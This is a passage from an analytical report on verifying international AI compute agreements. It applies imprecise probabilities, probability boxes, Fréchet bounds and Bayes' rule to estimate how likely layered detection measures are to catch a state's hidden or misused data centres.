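Someone could resist the second premise by appealing to the principle of indifference, but the principle gives different answers depending on how the unknown quantity is expressed. An argument by Chandler (2014), reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why. If there is no reason to favour any detection rate p between 0.10 and 0.60, the principle treats all these rates as equally likely, which gives a detection probability of 0.35. The same range can be expressed as 1/p, the average number of violations until the first detection, which is between 1.67 and 10. Treating all those values as equally likely gives a detection probability of about 0.22.

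Both analysts used the same evidence and the same principle, and differ only in the scale to which they applied the principle. Their answers fall on opposite sides of 0.25, the deterrence threshold when the loss from being caught is three times the gain from cheating. Nothing known about whistleblowers favours one scale over the other.

The precise Bayesian, who thinks that every belief should be a single probability distribution, replies mainly to the third premise, arguing that the weight of evidence behind a belief affects how much it changes when new evidence arrives. If whistleblowers expose one violation, an analyst with a uniform distribution from 0.10 to 0.60 raises the probability of exposing the next from 0.35 to 0.41. An analyst who knew that the rate was 0.35 would keep it at 0.35. The full distribution therefore represents ignorance, even though its average does not. It also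 gives a 30% probability that the rate is below the deterrence threshold of 0.25.

This is a good answer to the charge that precise probabilities cannot represent ignorance, but it does not justify the particular distribution. The analyst who applied indifference to 1/p would put the probability that the rate is below 0.25 at 72% rather than 30%. A precise Bayesian can accept this as an honest difference of opinion, but the parties to an agreement could not then use the evidence to settle it.

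The reply also leaves a common pattern of choices unexplained. In Daniel Ellsberg's (1961) experiment, an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Someone who maximises average winnings would make the first choice only if they thought red more likely than blue, and the second only if they thought it less likely, so no single distribution allows both. Both choices are consistent with a credal set in which the probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3, if people prefer bets with known odds.

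Critics suggest that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn. If so, people may be applying a sensible rule from ordinary life, and precise probabilities can explain their choices. The suspicion is reasonable in arms control, because the violator may know the layer's weaknesses and chooses whether and how to attack it. A Verifier therefore has reason to be cautious about untested layers, whether or not the critics are right about the urn.

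A weaker point in the argument is that the interval has sharp ends. If the evidence does not justify 0.35 over 0.36, it is hard to see how it could justify a lower limit of 0.10 over 0.11. One could put a range around each end, then a range around the ends of those, with no natural place to stop. The encyclopedia's practical answer is to use a more complicated description only as far as the problem requires. For the illustrative regime, moving the lower end from 0.10 to 0.12 does not change whether the interval includes the threshold of 0.25, but an end close to the threshold would deserve more care.

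The width of an interval does not reliably show how little evidence there is. Two good witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide interval. New evidence can widen an interval, which philosophers call dilation. It can also leave an interval that initially runs from 0 to 1 unchanged, which they call inertia.

### The objection from accuracy

Some philosophers hold that rules about belief are justified only if they help make beliefs accurate. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Miriam Schoenfield (2017) argues that people who take this view must reject any requirement to hold imprecise beliefs. She finds that even permitting them is hard to justify.

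The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared distance between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives a probability of 0.35 that whistleblowers will expose the violation scores about 0.42 if they do and 0.12 if they do not. There is no obvious way to score an interval such as 0.10 to 0.60.

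| Belief and how to score it | Score if exposed | Score if not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The single number 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 to 0.60, average score of the two ends | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 to 0.60, score of whichever end is closer | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0 to 1, score of whichever end is closer | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the scores of the two ends makes the interval score worse than a single estimate of 0.35 whatever happens, so nobody who cared only about accuracy would choose the interval. Scoring only the end closer to the outcome makes the interval always score better than 0.35, but it also gives a perfect score to the interval from 0 to 1, which requires no knowledge.

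A reasonable measure of accuracy should not make every interval worse than some single number in all circumstances. It also should not make a single number worse than an interval in all circumstances, because sometimes a single number is plainly right, as with a fair coin. Schoenfield shows that, under plausible assumptions about the measure, every imprecise belief about whether one event happens is exactly as accurate as some precise belief, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the imprecise one.

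Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, reach a related conclusion from a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. A strictly proper scoring rule is one under which people expect their best score only if they report what they believe. The Brier score is such a rule for precise probabilities, but the theorem shows that none exists for imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem to challenge Joyce, who holds both that rational beliefs aim at accuracy and that they should often be imprecise.

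The theorem leaves some room for imprecision. Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, finds that some measures of accuracy favor imprecise beliefs when combined with suitable rules for choosing between them. Urbaniak replies to Schoenfield that her result holds only for an artificially narrow set of propositions. He argues that if the beliefs include claims about how often an event happens, there are clear cases in which the person with precise beliefs is less accurate.

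Schoenfield has since worked on a version of the accuracy view that allows imprecision. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield object that standard accuracy approaches would let people switch between precise and imprecise beliefs without new evidence. They propose instead that it can be rational to switch from an imprecise belief to an arbitrary precise one, but never the reverse.

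The accuracy objection is stronger against a theory of ideal belief than against the use of intervals in a published assessment. An interval tells readers which detection probabilities the evidence excludes, which is useful even if the interval gets no credit for accuracy. But the lack of a good scoring rule makes it harder for an inspectorate to choose which experts to rely on. It could score experts on their predictions about staged violations if they give single numbers, but it has no equally sound way to score them if they give ranges.

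### A probability box for time to detection

An interval for the probability of detection by one deadline does not cover earlier or later deadlines. To cover them all, an analyst can draw a cumulative distribution function F(t), which gives the probability that detection happens within t months. If the curve is uncertain, the analyst can draw a lower and an upper curve that bound the true one. This pair of curves is called a probability box, or p-box.

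Suppose, for illustration, that a violation comes to light at a constant monthly rate λ, and all that the Verifier knows about λ is that it lies between 0.02 and 0.10. "Constant" means that a project which has stayed secret for two years is as likely to come to light next month as one that began yesterday. The probability of detection within t months is then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

Setting λ to 0.02 gives the lower curve, and setting it to 0.10 gives the upper one.

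| Months since the violation began (illustrative) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.998 |

The probability box, read horizontally, gives a range of times for each probability of detection. The probability reaches 50% after 7 months on the upper curve and after 35 months on the lower one. Each curve rises gradually because the time of detection depends on chance, while the gap between them reflects the Verifier's ignorance of the detection rate. If the Verifier learned the exact rate, the gap would close, but the date of detection would still be uncertain.

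The box contains every curve that never falls and stays between the bounds, not only the constant-rate curves used to build it. For example, the probability of detection could follow the lower curve to 0.21 just before month 12, jump to 0.70 when staff are due for security interviews, and stay there until month 60. A project still undetected after the interviews would then have no chance of being detected for the next four years, which is impossible at a constant rate.

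The extra curves matter for questions that involve more than one date. With a constant rate between 0.02 and 0.10, the probability that detection comes between months 12 and 24 is between 0.17 and 0.25. The box alone gives bounds of 0 and 0.70. An analyst who trusts the constant-rate model should therefore use it instead of the box for such calculations.

The box also excludes some possibilities that a Verifier should worry about. If the violator chose staff so loyal that nobody talked in the first year, the probability of detection at 12 months would be close to zero, well below the lower bound of 0.21. If there were a 40% chance that the secret would never come out, the true curve would level off at 0.60 and eventually fall below the lower bound, which keeps rising towards 1. Ferson and colleagues warn that results based on an assumed type of distribution depend on that assumption. The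 box covers errors in the rate within its range and some other shapes of curve, but not every way in which the constant-rate model could fail.

An analyst can also turn a p-box into a Dempster–Shafer structure by cutting it into horizontal slices. The slice between probabilities 0.40 and 0.50 starts where the upper curve reaches 0.40, at 5 months, and ends where the lower curve reaches 0.50, at 35 months. The interval from 5 to 35 months gets a mass of 0.10, the height of the slice. Repeating this for every slice gives a list of intervals and masses that a computer can handle easily.

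Converting probability masses on intervals into a p-box can lose information. Suppose one analyst assigns half the mass to detection between 1 and 3 months and half to detection between 2 and 4 months. Another assigns half to between 1 and 4 months and half to between 2 and 3 months. Both get the same p-box, but only the second analyst's assignment implies at least a 50% chance of detection between 2 and 3 months.

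### Narrowing the box

A Verifier may know something about the time to detection without knowing the shape of its distribution. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) defines a probability box (p-box) by the sharpest bounds that the available information implies, so each additional fact can only tighten the box or leave it unchanged.

Suppose, again for illustration, that every violation comes to light within 60 months and nothing else is known. The probability of detection within 12 months, or within 24, can then be anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose that the Verifier learns that the mean time to detection is 20 months. Very early detection cannot be too likely, because even if every other violation lasted the full 60 months, the mean would be too low. If a fraction q of violations came to light at exactly 12 months and the rest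 at 60, a mean of 20 would require

12q + 60(1 − q) = 20,

which gives q = 0.83. This is the upper bound at 12 months. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of 0.17 at 24 months. If fewer than 17% of violations came to light by then, the mean would be above 20 months even if those few came to light immediately.

If some violations lasted longer than 60 months but the mean was still 20, the lower bound would still hold but the upper bound would not, because a few very long violations could offset many early detections in the mean. A mean is also difficult to learn in practice, since it depends heavily on the longest violations, which the Verifier is least likely to know about.

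A known quantile, such as the median, fixes one point on the true curve. If the median is 18 months, the probability of detection is at most 0.50 at 12 months and at least 0.50 at 24. Knowing the median gives tighter bounds at both dates than knowing the mean.

| What the Verifier knows (illustrative) | Detection within 12 months | Detection within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation comes to light within 60 months | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
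| The same, and the mean is 20 months | 0 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 1 |
| The same maximum, and the median is 18 months | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Constant rate between 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.21 to 0.70 | 0.38 to 0.91 |
| Constant rate, and the mean is 20 months | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The last row contains single numbers because a constant rate is one divided by the mean, so a mean of 20 months fixes the rate at 0.05 per month. Without the constant-rate assumption, the same mean leaves a wide range at both dates.

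A quantile has a similarly uneven effect on the constant-rate box. Suppose the Verifier learns that exactly 40% of violations are detected within 12 months. If the rate is constant, it is about 0.043 per month, and the probability of detection within 24 months is 0.64. If the Verifier trusts only the box, the range at 24 months narrows only from 0.38–0.91 to 0.40–0.91. The precision of the 0.64 comes almost entirely from assuming a constant rate, which a violator could undermine by recruiting more carefully as the project goes on.

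## Combining layers when their dependence is unknown

In the illustrative regime, three layers could detect a state's misuse of a declared data centre (route A): chip security features, network taps and the whistleblower programme. Two layers could detect a state's construction of a hidden data centre (route B): the whistleblower programme and national intelligence. To judge the regime as a whole, the Verifier needs the probability that at least one layer detects the violation. It cannot calculate this from the separate detection probabilities alone, because it also depends on whether the layers tend to miss the same violations.

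### The usual formula

A violation escapes only if every layer on its route misses it. If the first layer has detection probability p₁, it misses with probability 1 − p₁. The chance that the first two layers both miss is 1 − p₁ multiplied by the chance that the second misses a violation that the first has already missed. Analysts usually assume that the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. The second factor is then simply 1 − p₂, and for n layers

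detection probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Under this formula, six independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch 98% of them. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", meaning that each rests on different assumptions and that a full version of each could verify compliance on its own. This doesn't guarantee statistical independence, because two layers that work in quite different ways can still fail together if the same opponent prepares for both.

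Applied to the midpoints of all four illustrative layers, the formula gives

1 − 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.93.

This number is misleading even if the layers are independent, because a violation on any one route never passes through all four layers. The probability of detection has to be calculated separately for each route. The midpoints give 1 − 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.85 on route A and 1 − 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.68 on route B.

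### The weakest route

Baker and colleagues divide verification into subgoals, such as confirming that declared data centres do only the work their owners report and confirming that no undeclared ones exist. A violator has to get past only one subgoal, and a rational violator chooses the one where it is least likely to be caught. The regime's detection probability is therefore approximately that of its weakest subgoal, as they explain in a footnote. Each route in the illustrative regime is a way past one subgoal, so the regime's detection probability is 0.68, the figure for route B. Perfect chip features would raise route A's detection probability to 1, but the regime's would remain 0.68.

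Baker and colleagues attach two caveats to the rule. The first is that practical considerations may lead a violator to take the riskier route. A hidden data centre needs land, power and secret construction, while a declared one already exists. If route B costs the violator an extra K, the condition for deterrence on that route changes from p > G / (G + L) to

p > (G − K) / (G + L),

where G is the gain from an undetected violation and L the loss from a detected one. With L = G and K = 0.2G, the threshold on route B falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The route that matters most for deterrence is then the one where detection falls furthest short of its own threshold, which need not be the one with the lowest detection probability.

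The second caveat concerns a violator that splits its violation into smaller parts. Suppose the state runs 5,000 H100-equivalents in a declared data centre and another 5,000 in a hidden one. All four layers now apply, and if each were as likely to detect half the violation as the whole, the detection probability would be the 0.93 calculated above. But smaller violations are usually harder to detect. If halving the size also halves each layer's detection probability, the combined probability under independence is 0.66, slightly below the 0.68 for route B alone. If halving the size cuts each layer's probability to a third, the combined probability is 0.50. Splitting can therefore help or hurt the violator, and Baker and colleagues note that the result also depends on the correlation between the parts. One remedy they suggest is a safety margin, such as setting the size that triggers scrutiny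 under each subgoal at half the size that the agreement as a whole is meant to catch.

The rule is also harder to apply to intervals than to midpoints. A higher detection probability in any layer can only raise the total, so a route's lower and upper bounds come from the lower and upper bounds of its layers. If the layers are independent, the range is 0.32 to 0.998 for route A and 0.37 to 0.88 for route B. Taking the smaller number at each end gives a range of 0.32 to 0.88 for the regime.

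The lower end comes from route A, although route B is weaker at the midpoints, so the Verifier cannot be sure which route is weaker. In a simulation that draws each layer's rate independently and uniformly from its interval, route A is weaker in about one draw in ten. A violator may know which route is weaker, since it can attack its own copies of the chips and taps before choosing a route. In this example, that knowledge reduces the regime's detection probability only slightly on average, from 0.675 to about 0.668. The reduction is much larger in cases where the violator has found a serious flaw.

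### Limits that hold for any dependence

Suppose the Verifier knows each layer's detection probability but nothing about how the layers depend on each other. The probability that at least one layer catches the violation still has limits. It cannot be lower than the largest single probability, because whenever the best layer succeeds, at least one layer has succeeded. It also cannot be higher than the sum of the probabilities, because the sum counts every success at least once and counts the overlaps more than once. No probability can exceed 1, so

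max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ detection probability ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

These are the Fréchet bounds for detection by at least one layer, the tightest limits possible when nothing is known about how the layers depend on each other. If a line of length 1 represents all the ways the violation could turn out, each layer covers a strip of it as long as that layer's detection probability. Together the strips cover the least when the shorter ones lie within the longest, which gives the length of the longest strip. They cover the most when laid end to end, which gives the sum of their lengths, up to 1. Both arrangements are consistent with the separate probabilities, so those probabilities alone can't give tighter bounds.

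In *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, Salako (2025) uses strips like these to prove a more general result. He traces the basic inequalities to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet, and credits Theodore Hailperin with extending them to any logical combination of events.

At the midpoints, the bounds are 0.55 to 1 for route A and 0.50 to 0.85 for route B. The low end for route A applies if the chip features and the whistleblowers catch only violations that the network taps would have caught anyway. The high end for route B applies if whistleblowers expose only violations that the intelligence agencies miss.

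When the separate probabilities are intervals, the lower bound uses their lower ends and the upper bound uses their upper ends. The range is then 0.20 to 1 for route A, 0.30 to 1 for route B, and 0.20 to 1 for the regime.

The upper limit of 1 requires layers that cover for each other's failures. If misses instead tend to occur together, the independence formula gives the upper limit. For two layers, "tend to occur together" means that the second is at least as likely to miss a violation that the first has missed as it is to miss violations in general:

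P(both miss) ≥ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality, so the detection probability is at most 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The same argument works for a third layer if it is at least as likely as usual to miss a violation that the first two missed.

| Illustrative regime | Route A | Route B | Whole regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints, independent layers | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
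| Midpoints, unknown dependence | 0.55 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Intervals, independent layers | 0.32 to 0.998 | 0.37 to 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| Intervals, misses tend to occur together | 0.20 to 0.998 | 0.30 to 0.88 | 0.20 to 0.88 |
| Intervals, unknown dependence | 0.20 to 1 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.20 to 1 |

The assumption about dependence can change the conclusion. When the loss from being caught is three times the gain, the deterrence threshold is 0.25. If the layers are assumed to be independent, the lower end of the regime's range is 0.32, which is above the threshold. Without assuming independence, the lower end is 0.20, so the Verifier can't be sure that the regime deters.

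### Why layers might fail together

Nobody has measured the dependence between layers of an AI agreement, because most of the layers do not exist. But the literature suggests several common causes (single facts or events that would defeat more than one layer at once).

One source of dependence is a shared supplier. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the main obstacles to relying on chip features. If the company that makes the chips, or another company answering to the same government, also made parts for the network taps, a single compromise could weaken both layers. Baker and colleagues think that taps can avoid much of this problem because the Verifier can choose who makes them, but a hastily set up regime might not have that choice.

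Another is a state service that works on several layers at once. Baker and colleagues point out that their setting differs from ordinary computer security because chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all collude under a coordinated government effort. Everyday security often relies on at least one of these parties being honest. A service with access to all of them could study chip features and taps together and wait until it could defeat both.

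The layers that depend on people also share a weakness, because the whistleblower programme and an intelligence agency's informants both need someone inside the project who is willing to talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) groups spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews together as human intelligence. Using a small, loyal team or automating the research would weaken all of them at once.

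National intelligence itself combines several methods, so an expert who gives an interval for this layer has already made a judgement, even if unstated, about the dependence between those methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it is hard to estimate from public information how well agencies can find hidden data centres when they combine all their methods.

A simple model shows how much a common cause can matter. Let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities that each of two layers misses, and let c be the probability that a common cause defeats both. Suppose the layers are otherwise independent. When the common cause is absent, the first layer misses with probability (m₁ − c)/(1 − c), which keeps its overall miss rate at m₁, and the second misses with probability (m₂ − c)/(1 − c). Then

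P(both miss) = c + (m₁ − c)(m₂ − c) / (1 − c).

| Probability of a common cause (illustrative) | Route A, if it defeats chip features and taps | Route B, if it defeats whistleblowers and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

All these figures use the midpoints, so each layer on its own is as good in the last row as in the first, and testing one layer at a time would not reveal the difference between the rows.

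The two columns also affect the regime's detection probability differently. A common cause that affects only the two technical layers never brings route A below route B, so the probability stays at 0.68. One that affects whistleblowers and intelligence lowers it directly. At these midpoints, an effective counterintelligence service is a more damaging common cause than a technical flaw, although technical flaws get most of the attention in research on AI verification.

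Dependence can also work in the Verifier's favour. Baker and colleagues argue that layers based on people make the technical layers less likely to fail. To get around chip features, a state might need people to find a flaw, alter a design or tamper with the hardware, and each of them could talk. Their other example is a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of this work, so hiring one creates new potential whistleblowers. In these cases a miss by one layer makes detection by another more likely, and the true detection probability could be higher than the independence formula gives.

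This effect seems most plausible between a technical layer and one based on people, although a state that needs extra accomplices will choose them for their loyalty. It is less plausible on route B, where both layers depend largely on the same staff. If misses on route B tend to occur together, its detection probability is at most 0.88. The detection probability of the whole regime is then also at most 0.88, whatever the dependence on route A, because the regime can be no better than its weakest route.

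Design choices can remove some common causes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, so that a hidden flaw in one would make the results differ unless the suppliers had coordinated. Buying chips and taps from separate supply chains has a similar purpose.

### Ignorance shared between layers

Dependence between misses is easy to confuse with shared ignorance about the layers' rates. Misses can be dependent even if the Verifier knows every rate exactly, as in the table of common causes. Shared ignorance means that the Verifier does not know the rates and would probably be wrong about several of them in the same direction. For example, if the other state's engineers are better at breaking hardware than the Verifier expects, both the chip features and the taps have lower detection rates than it expects.

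The difference matters for Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose an analyst treats each rate on route A as uniform over its interval, draws the three rates independently many times, and applies the independence formula to each draw. The average result is 0.85, the same as the point estimate from the midpoints, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages.

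Now suppose that in each draw all three rates are at the same relative position within their intervals, so that if one is a quarter of the way up, the others are too. The average falls to 0.79, although the formula for combining the layers and the distribution of each rate are unchanged.

Dependence between the rates changes the chance of a bad outcome much more than it changes the average. The detection probability on route A falls below 0.5 in about 1% of cases when the rates are drawn independently, but in about one case in eight when they move together. An analyst who reported the 1% figure would nearly rule out a possibility that the evidence leaves open, only because the software drew the inputs separately.

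The interval calculation avoids this problem because its lower end for route A, 0.32, assumes that all three rates are at their lowest together. But it also assumes that the layers' misses are independent once the rates are fixed, and only the Fréchet bounds remove that assumption. Replacing a simulation with intervals therefore accounts for shared ignorance about the rates, but not for common causes that make several layers miss together.

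Iskandar studied dependence between uncertain inputs, which is closer to shared ignorance than to layers missing the same violation. In his example, inspectors must decide how many animals in an imported herd to test for a disease. An infected animal that gets through may cause an outbreak, but if a test finds one, the inspectors destroy the herd. Two inputs, the probability of infection (between 0.0002 and 0.0032) and the cost of an outbreak (between 5 and 20 million), are p-boxes. The other two, the test's sensitivity (how often it recognises an infected animal) and specificity (how often it clears a healthy one), have ordinary distributions.

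Iskandar calculated the range for the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million, under eleven sets of assumptions about how the four inputs depend on each other. The lower end was always 0. The upper end was 0.477 when all the inputs were independent and 0.463 when he used Gaussian copulas to specify the dependence within each of two pairs of inputs. A copula is a function that describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies on its own. The upper end was highest, at 0.525, when he left the dependence between the two pairs unknown.

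He concludes that analysts should have to defend an assumption of independence rather than adopt it as a convenient default. His numbers support this, although the unknown dependence mattered much less than the uncertain inputs. Leaving the dependence between the pairs open added about 0.05 to a range that was already 0.477 wide because of those inputs. Specifying a dependence made the range slightly narrower than independence did, so independence is not always the optimistic choice. Some of the smaller differences are probably numerical error. For example, leaving a dependence unknown should never give a narrower range than specifying it, but the upper end is 0.462 in one scenario with unknown dependence and 0.463 in the matching scenario with a specified one.

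The illustrative regime shows a similar pattern. With each interval fixed at its midpoint, unknown dependence alone produces a range 0.35 wide. If the layers are assumed to be independent, the intervals alone produce a range 0.56 wide. Both sources of uncertainty together produce a range 0.80 wide. Better knowledge of dependence would therefore still leave the Verifier with a wide range.

### What partial knowledge of dependence buys

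Analysts often have partial knowledge of dependence. Iskandar lists typical cases, such as knowing the direction of an association, a plausible range for a correlation, or a constraint from the problem's structure. Knowing only the direction can help. If the Verifier is confident that misses on each route tend to occur together, the upper end of the regime's range falls from 1 to 0.88, although the lower end stays at 0.20.

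For two layers, a single further number settles the matter:

detection probability = p₁ + p₂ − P(both catch it).

At the midpoints, the detection probability on route B is 0.35 + 0.50 − P(both layers catch the violation). If tests showed that between 20% and 30% of violations would be caught by both layers, the detection probability would be between 0.55 and 0.65. A limit on the correlation also narrows the range. If the correlation between the two layers' misses is between 0 and 0.3, the detection probability on route B is between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 when the dependence is unknown.

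With three or more layers, information about pairs narrows the range for the combined probability of detection but does not determine its exact value. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) reviews bounds calculated from the probabilities of single events and of pairs. Even if any two of route A's three layers are independent, with their probabilities at the midpoints, the three together may be dependent. For example, two layers could each have an even chance of missing, independently, while the third misses exactly when the first two give the same result. Any two of the three are then independent, but the results of any two determine the result of the third.

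For route A, assuming only that every pair of layers is independent gives a range of 0.78 to 0.93. This range is much narrower than the 0.55 to 1 for unknown dependence, but it still extends above and below the 0.85 for full independence.

*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) proves that the Fréchet upper bound is at most 4/3 of the tightest upper bound for pairwise independent events. Knowing that every pair of layers is independent can therefore lower the upper bound by at most a quarter. Two independent layers that each have a 0.50 chance of success reach this limit, because the upper bound on the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 1 to 0.75.

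Experts could also put bounds on the whole pattern of dependence between layers, but these bounds may contradict each other. In *Dense Alternating Sign Matrices and Imprecise Copulas*, Košir, Perrone and Stopar (2026) construct pairs of bounds that satisfy the usual definition of an imprecise copula even though no copula lies between them. An analyst would need to check the experts' bounds for consistency before using them.

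The most direct way to learn about the dependence is to stage the same violation against several layers at once and record which violations get past both layers. Testing each layer separately gives only the separate rates. A joint test costs little more than two separate ones if the testers have to stage the violations anyway. Like any staged test, however, it may not represent real violations well. A hostile state would look for attacks that defeat several layers together, so misses may overlap more in a real violation than in a test whose attacks came from a general list.

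The other option is to ask experts about the dependence. Iskandar notes that existing methods for questioning experts in his field, health economics, focus on single quantities, and he calls for new methods that people unfamiliar with copulas could use. For an AI agreement, a suitable question might be, "If the taps had missed this violation, how likely is it that the chip features would have missed it too?" An expert can answer that without knowing any theory of dependence, and multiplying the answer by the probability that the taps miss gives the probability that both miss.

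### Requiring two layers to agree

All the results so far count a violation as detected if any one layer catches it. This rule also makes false alarms more likely, since any layer can raise one. If each of the three layers on route A had a false-alarm rate of 0.05, an invented figure, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 0.14 if the layers were independent and anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 if their dependence were unknown. A Verifier might therefore wait until two layers agree before accusing anyone.

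Salako's formulas also cover this rule, and for route A a short argument gives the same answer. At the midpoints, the average number of layers that catch a violation is 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.35 = 1.4, whatever their dependence. Let q be the probability that at least two layers catch it. Two or three layers catch each such violation, and at most one catches each of the others. The average is therefore at least 2q, so q is at most 0.70. The average is also at most 3q + (1 − q), so q is at least 0.20. If the layers are independent, q is 0.45.

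| Illustrative regime at the midpoints | Independent layers | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Route A, at least one of three layers | 0.85 | 0.55 to 1 |
| Route A, at least two of three layers | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| Route B, at least one of two layers | 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Route B, both layers | 0.18 | 0 to 0.35 |

Reducing false alarms lowers the chance of detection most on route B, which has only two layers, both of which must succeed. Under the weakest-route rule, the regime's detection probability would fall from 0.68 to 0.18 if the layers were independent.

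Dependence between the layers also has the opposite effect under this rule. When layers tend to catch the same violations, a second layer adds less to the chance of catching a violation at all, but is more likely to confirm what the first found. On route B, the arrangement that gives the lowest probability of detection by at least one layer, 0.50, also gives the highest probability of detection by both, 0.35. So whether a Verifier should want overlapping layers depends on how much evidence it needs before it acts.

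## From a detection interval to a judgement on compliance

A detection probability is the chance of an alarm if the other state is cheating. But governments usually want to know how likely the other state is to be cheating, given that the regime has or hasn't raised an alarm. That probability also depends on the false-alarm rate and on the prior probability of violation, which is the probability that the Verifier gives to cheating before it sees the results.

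### Bayes' rule for one reporting period

Suppose the illustrative regime reports every six months, with a prior probability of violation of 0.2, a detection probability of 0.68 (the earlier point estimate) and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. In 1,000 such periods, the other state would cheat in 200 and comply in 800. The regime would raise an alarm in 136 of the 200 and in 40 of the 800, so 136 of its 176 alarms, or 77%, would be genuine. It would raise no alarm in 64 periods with a violation and 760 without one, so the probability of a violation in a period without an alarm is 64/824, or 8%.

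The 8% is the share of silent periods in which there was a violation. It is easily confused with the 32%, which is the share of violations that end in silence because the regime misses them.

Bayes' rule gives the same results for any inputs. If v is the prior probability of violation, d the probability of an alarm when there is a violation, and α the false-alarm rate, then

P(violation | no alarm) = v(1 − d) / [v(1 − d) + (1 − v)(1 − α)]

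P(violation | alarm) = vd / [vd + (1 − v)α].

The prior is the hardest of the three to justify. An analyst could base it on how often states have broken similar agreements, what this state would gain by cheating, or what intelligence agencies report about its plans. There is no track record to show which prior is right, so two governments that trust the other side to different degrees would choose different priors.

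### Updating every member of the set

When the inputs are intervals, each combination of v, d and α defines one probability distribution, and together these distributions form a credal set. The generalised Bayes rule applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, except those that gave the observed result a probability of zero. Excluding those is standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The smallest and largest posterior probabilities are the new lower and upper probabilities.

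For the illustrative regime with independent layers, d lies between 0.32 and 0.88. Let the false-alarm rate be between 0.01 and 0.10, another invented range. After silence, the probability of violation is highest when detection is poor and false alarms are common:

0.2 × 0.68 / (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.16.

It is lowest, at 0.03, when detection is good and false alarms are rare.

| Illustrative inputs | Violation, given no alarm | Violation, given an alarm |
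|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.2, detection 0.68, false alarms 0.05 | 8% | 77% |
| Prior 0.2, detection 0.32 to 0.88, false alarms 0.01 to 0.10 | 3% to 16% | 44% to 96% |
| The same, with detection 0.20 to 1 (unknown dependence) | 0% to 18% | 33% to 96% |
| Prior 0.1 to 0.4, detection 0.32 to 0.88, false alarms 0.01 to 0.10 | 1% to 33% | 26% to 98% |

An alarm in the second row could mean that a violation is slightly less likely than not, or that it is almost certain. The absence of an alarm is more informative in that row, but at the upper end it lowers the probability of violation only from 20% to 16%.

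The ranges in the last row overlap, so a figure of 30% is possible after either an alarm or silence. The regime is still informative, because every member of the set gives a violation a higher probability after an alarm than after silence. The two ranges don't show this, but the individual members do. For example, the member that gives 26% after an alarm started at 10% and would have fallen to 8% after silence.

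The numerator and denominator of the formula share the same inputs, so bounding them separately is a mistake. In the second row, the probability of a violation with an alarm is at most 0.176, and the probability of an alarm is at least 0.072. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 2.4, but a probability can't exceed 1.

### Which input widens the range

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Silence multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − d)/(1 − α), and an alarm multiplies them by d/α. If the false-alarm rate α is between 0.01 and 0.10, its exact value hardly matters after silence, because 1 − α only varies between 0.90 and 0.99. It matters a great deal after an alarm, because dividing d by 0.01 gives ten times as much as dividing it by 0.10.

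The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at a prior of 0.2, a detection probability of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

| Input varied (illustrative) | Violation, given no alarm | Violation, given an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, 0.1 to 0.4 | 4% to 18% | 60% to 90% |
| Detection probability, 0.32 to 0.88 | 3% to 15% | 62% to 81% |
| False-alarm rate, 0.01 to 0.10 | 7% to 8% | 63% to 94% |

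When there is no alarm, the prior widens the range most, and the detection probability widens it almost as much. After an alarm, the false-alarm rate and the prior matter about equally, and the detection probability matters least. A Verifier that wants to know whether to believe its alarms should therefore measure the false-alarm rate before refining its estimate of the detection probability.

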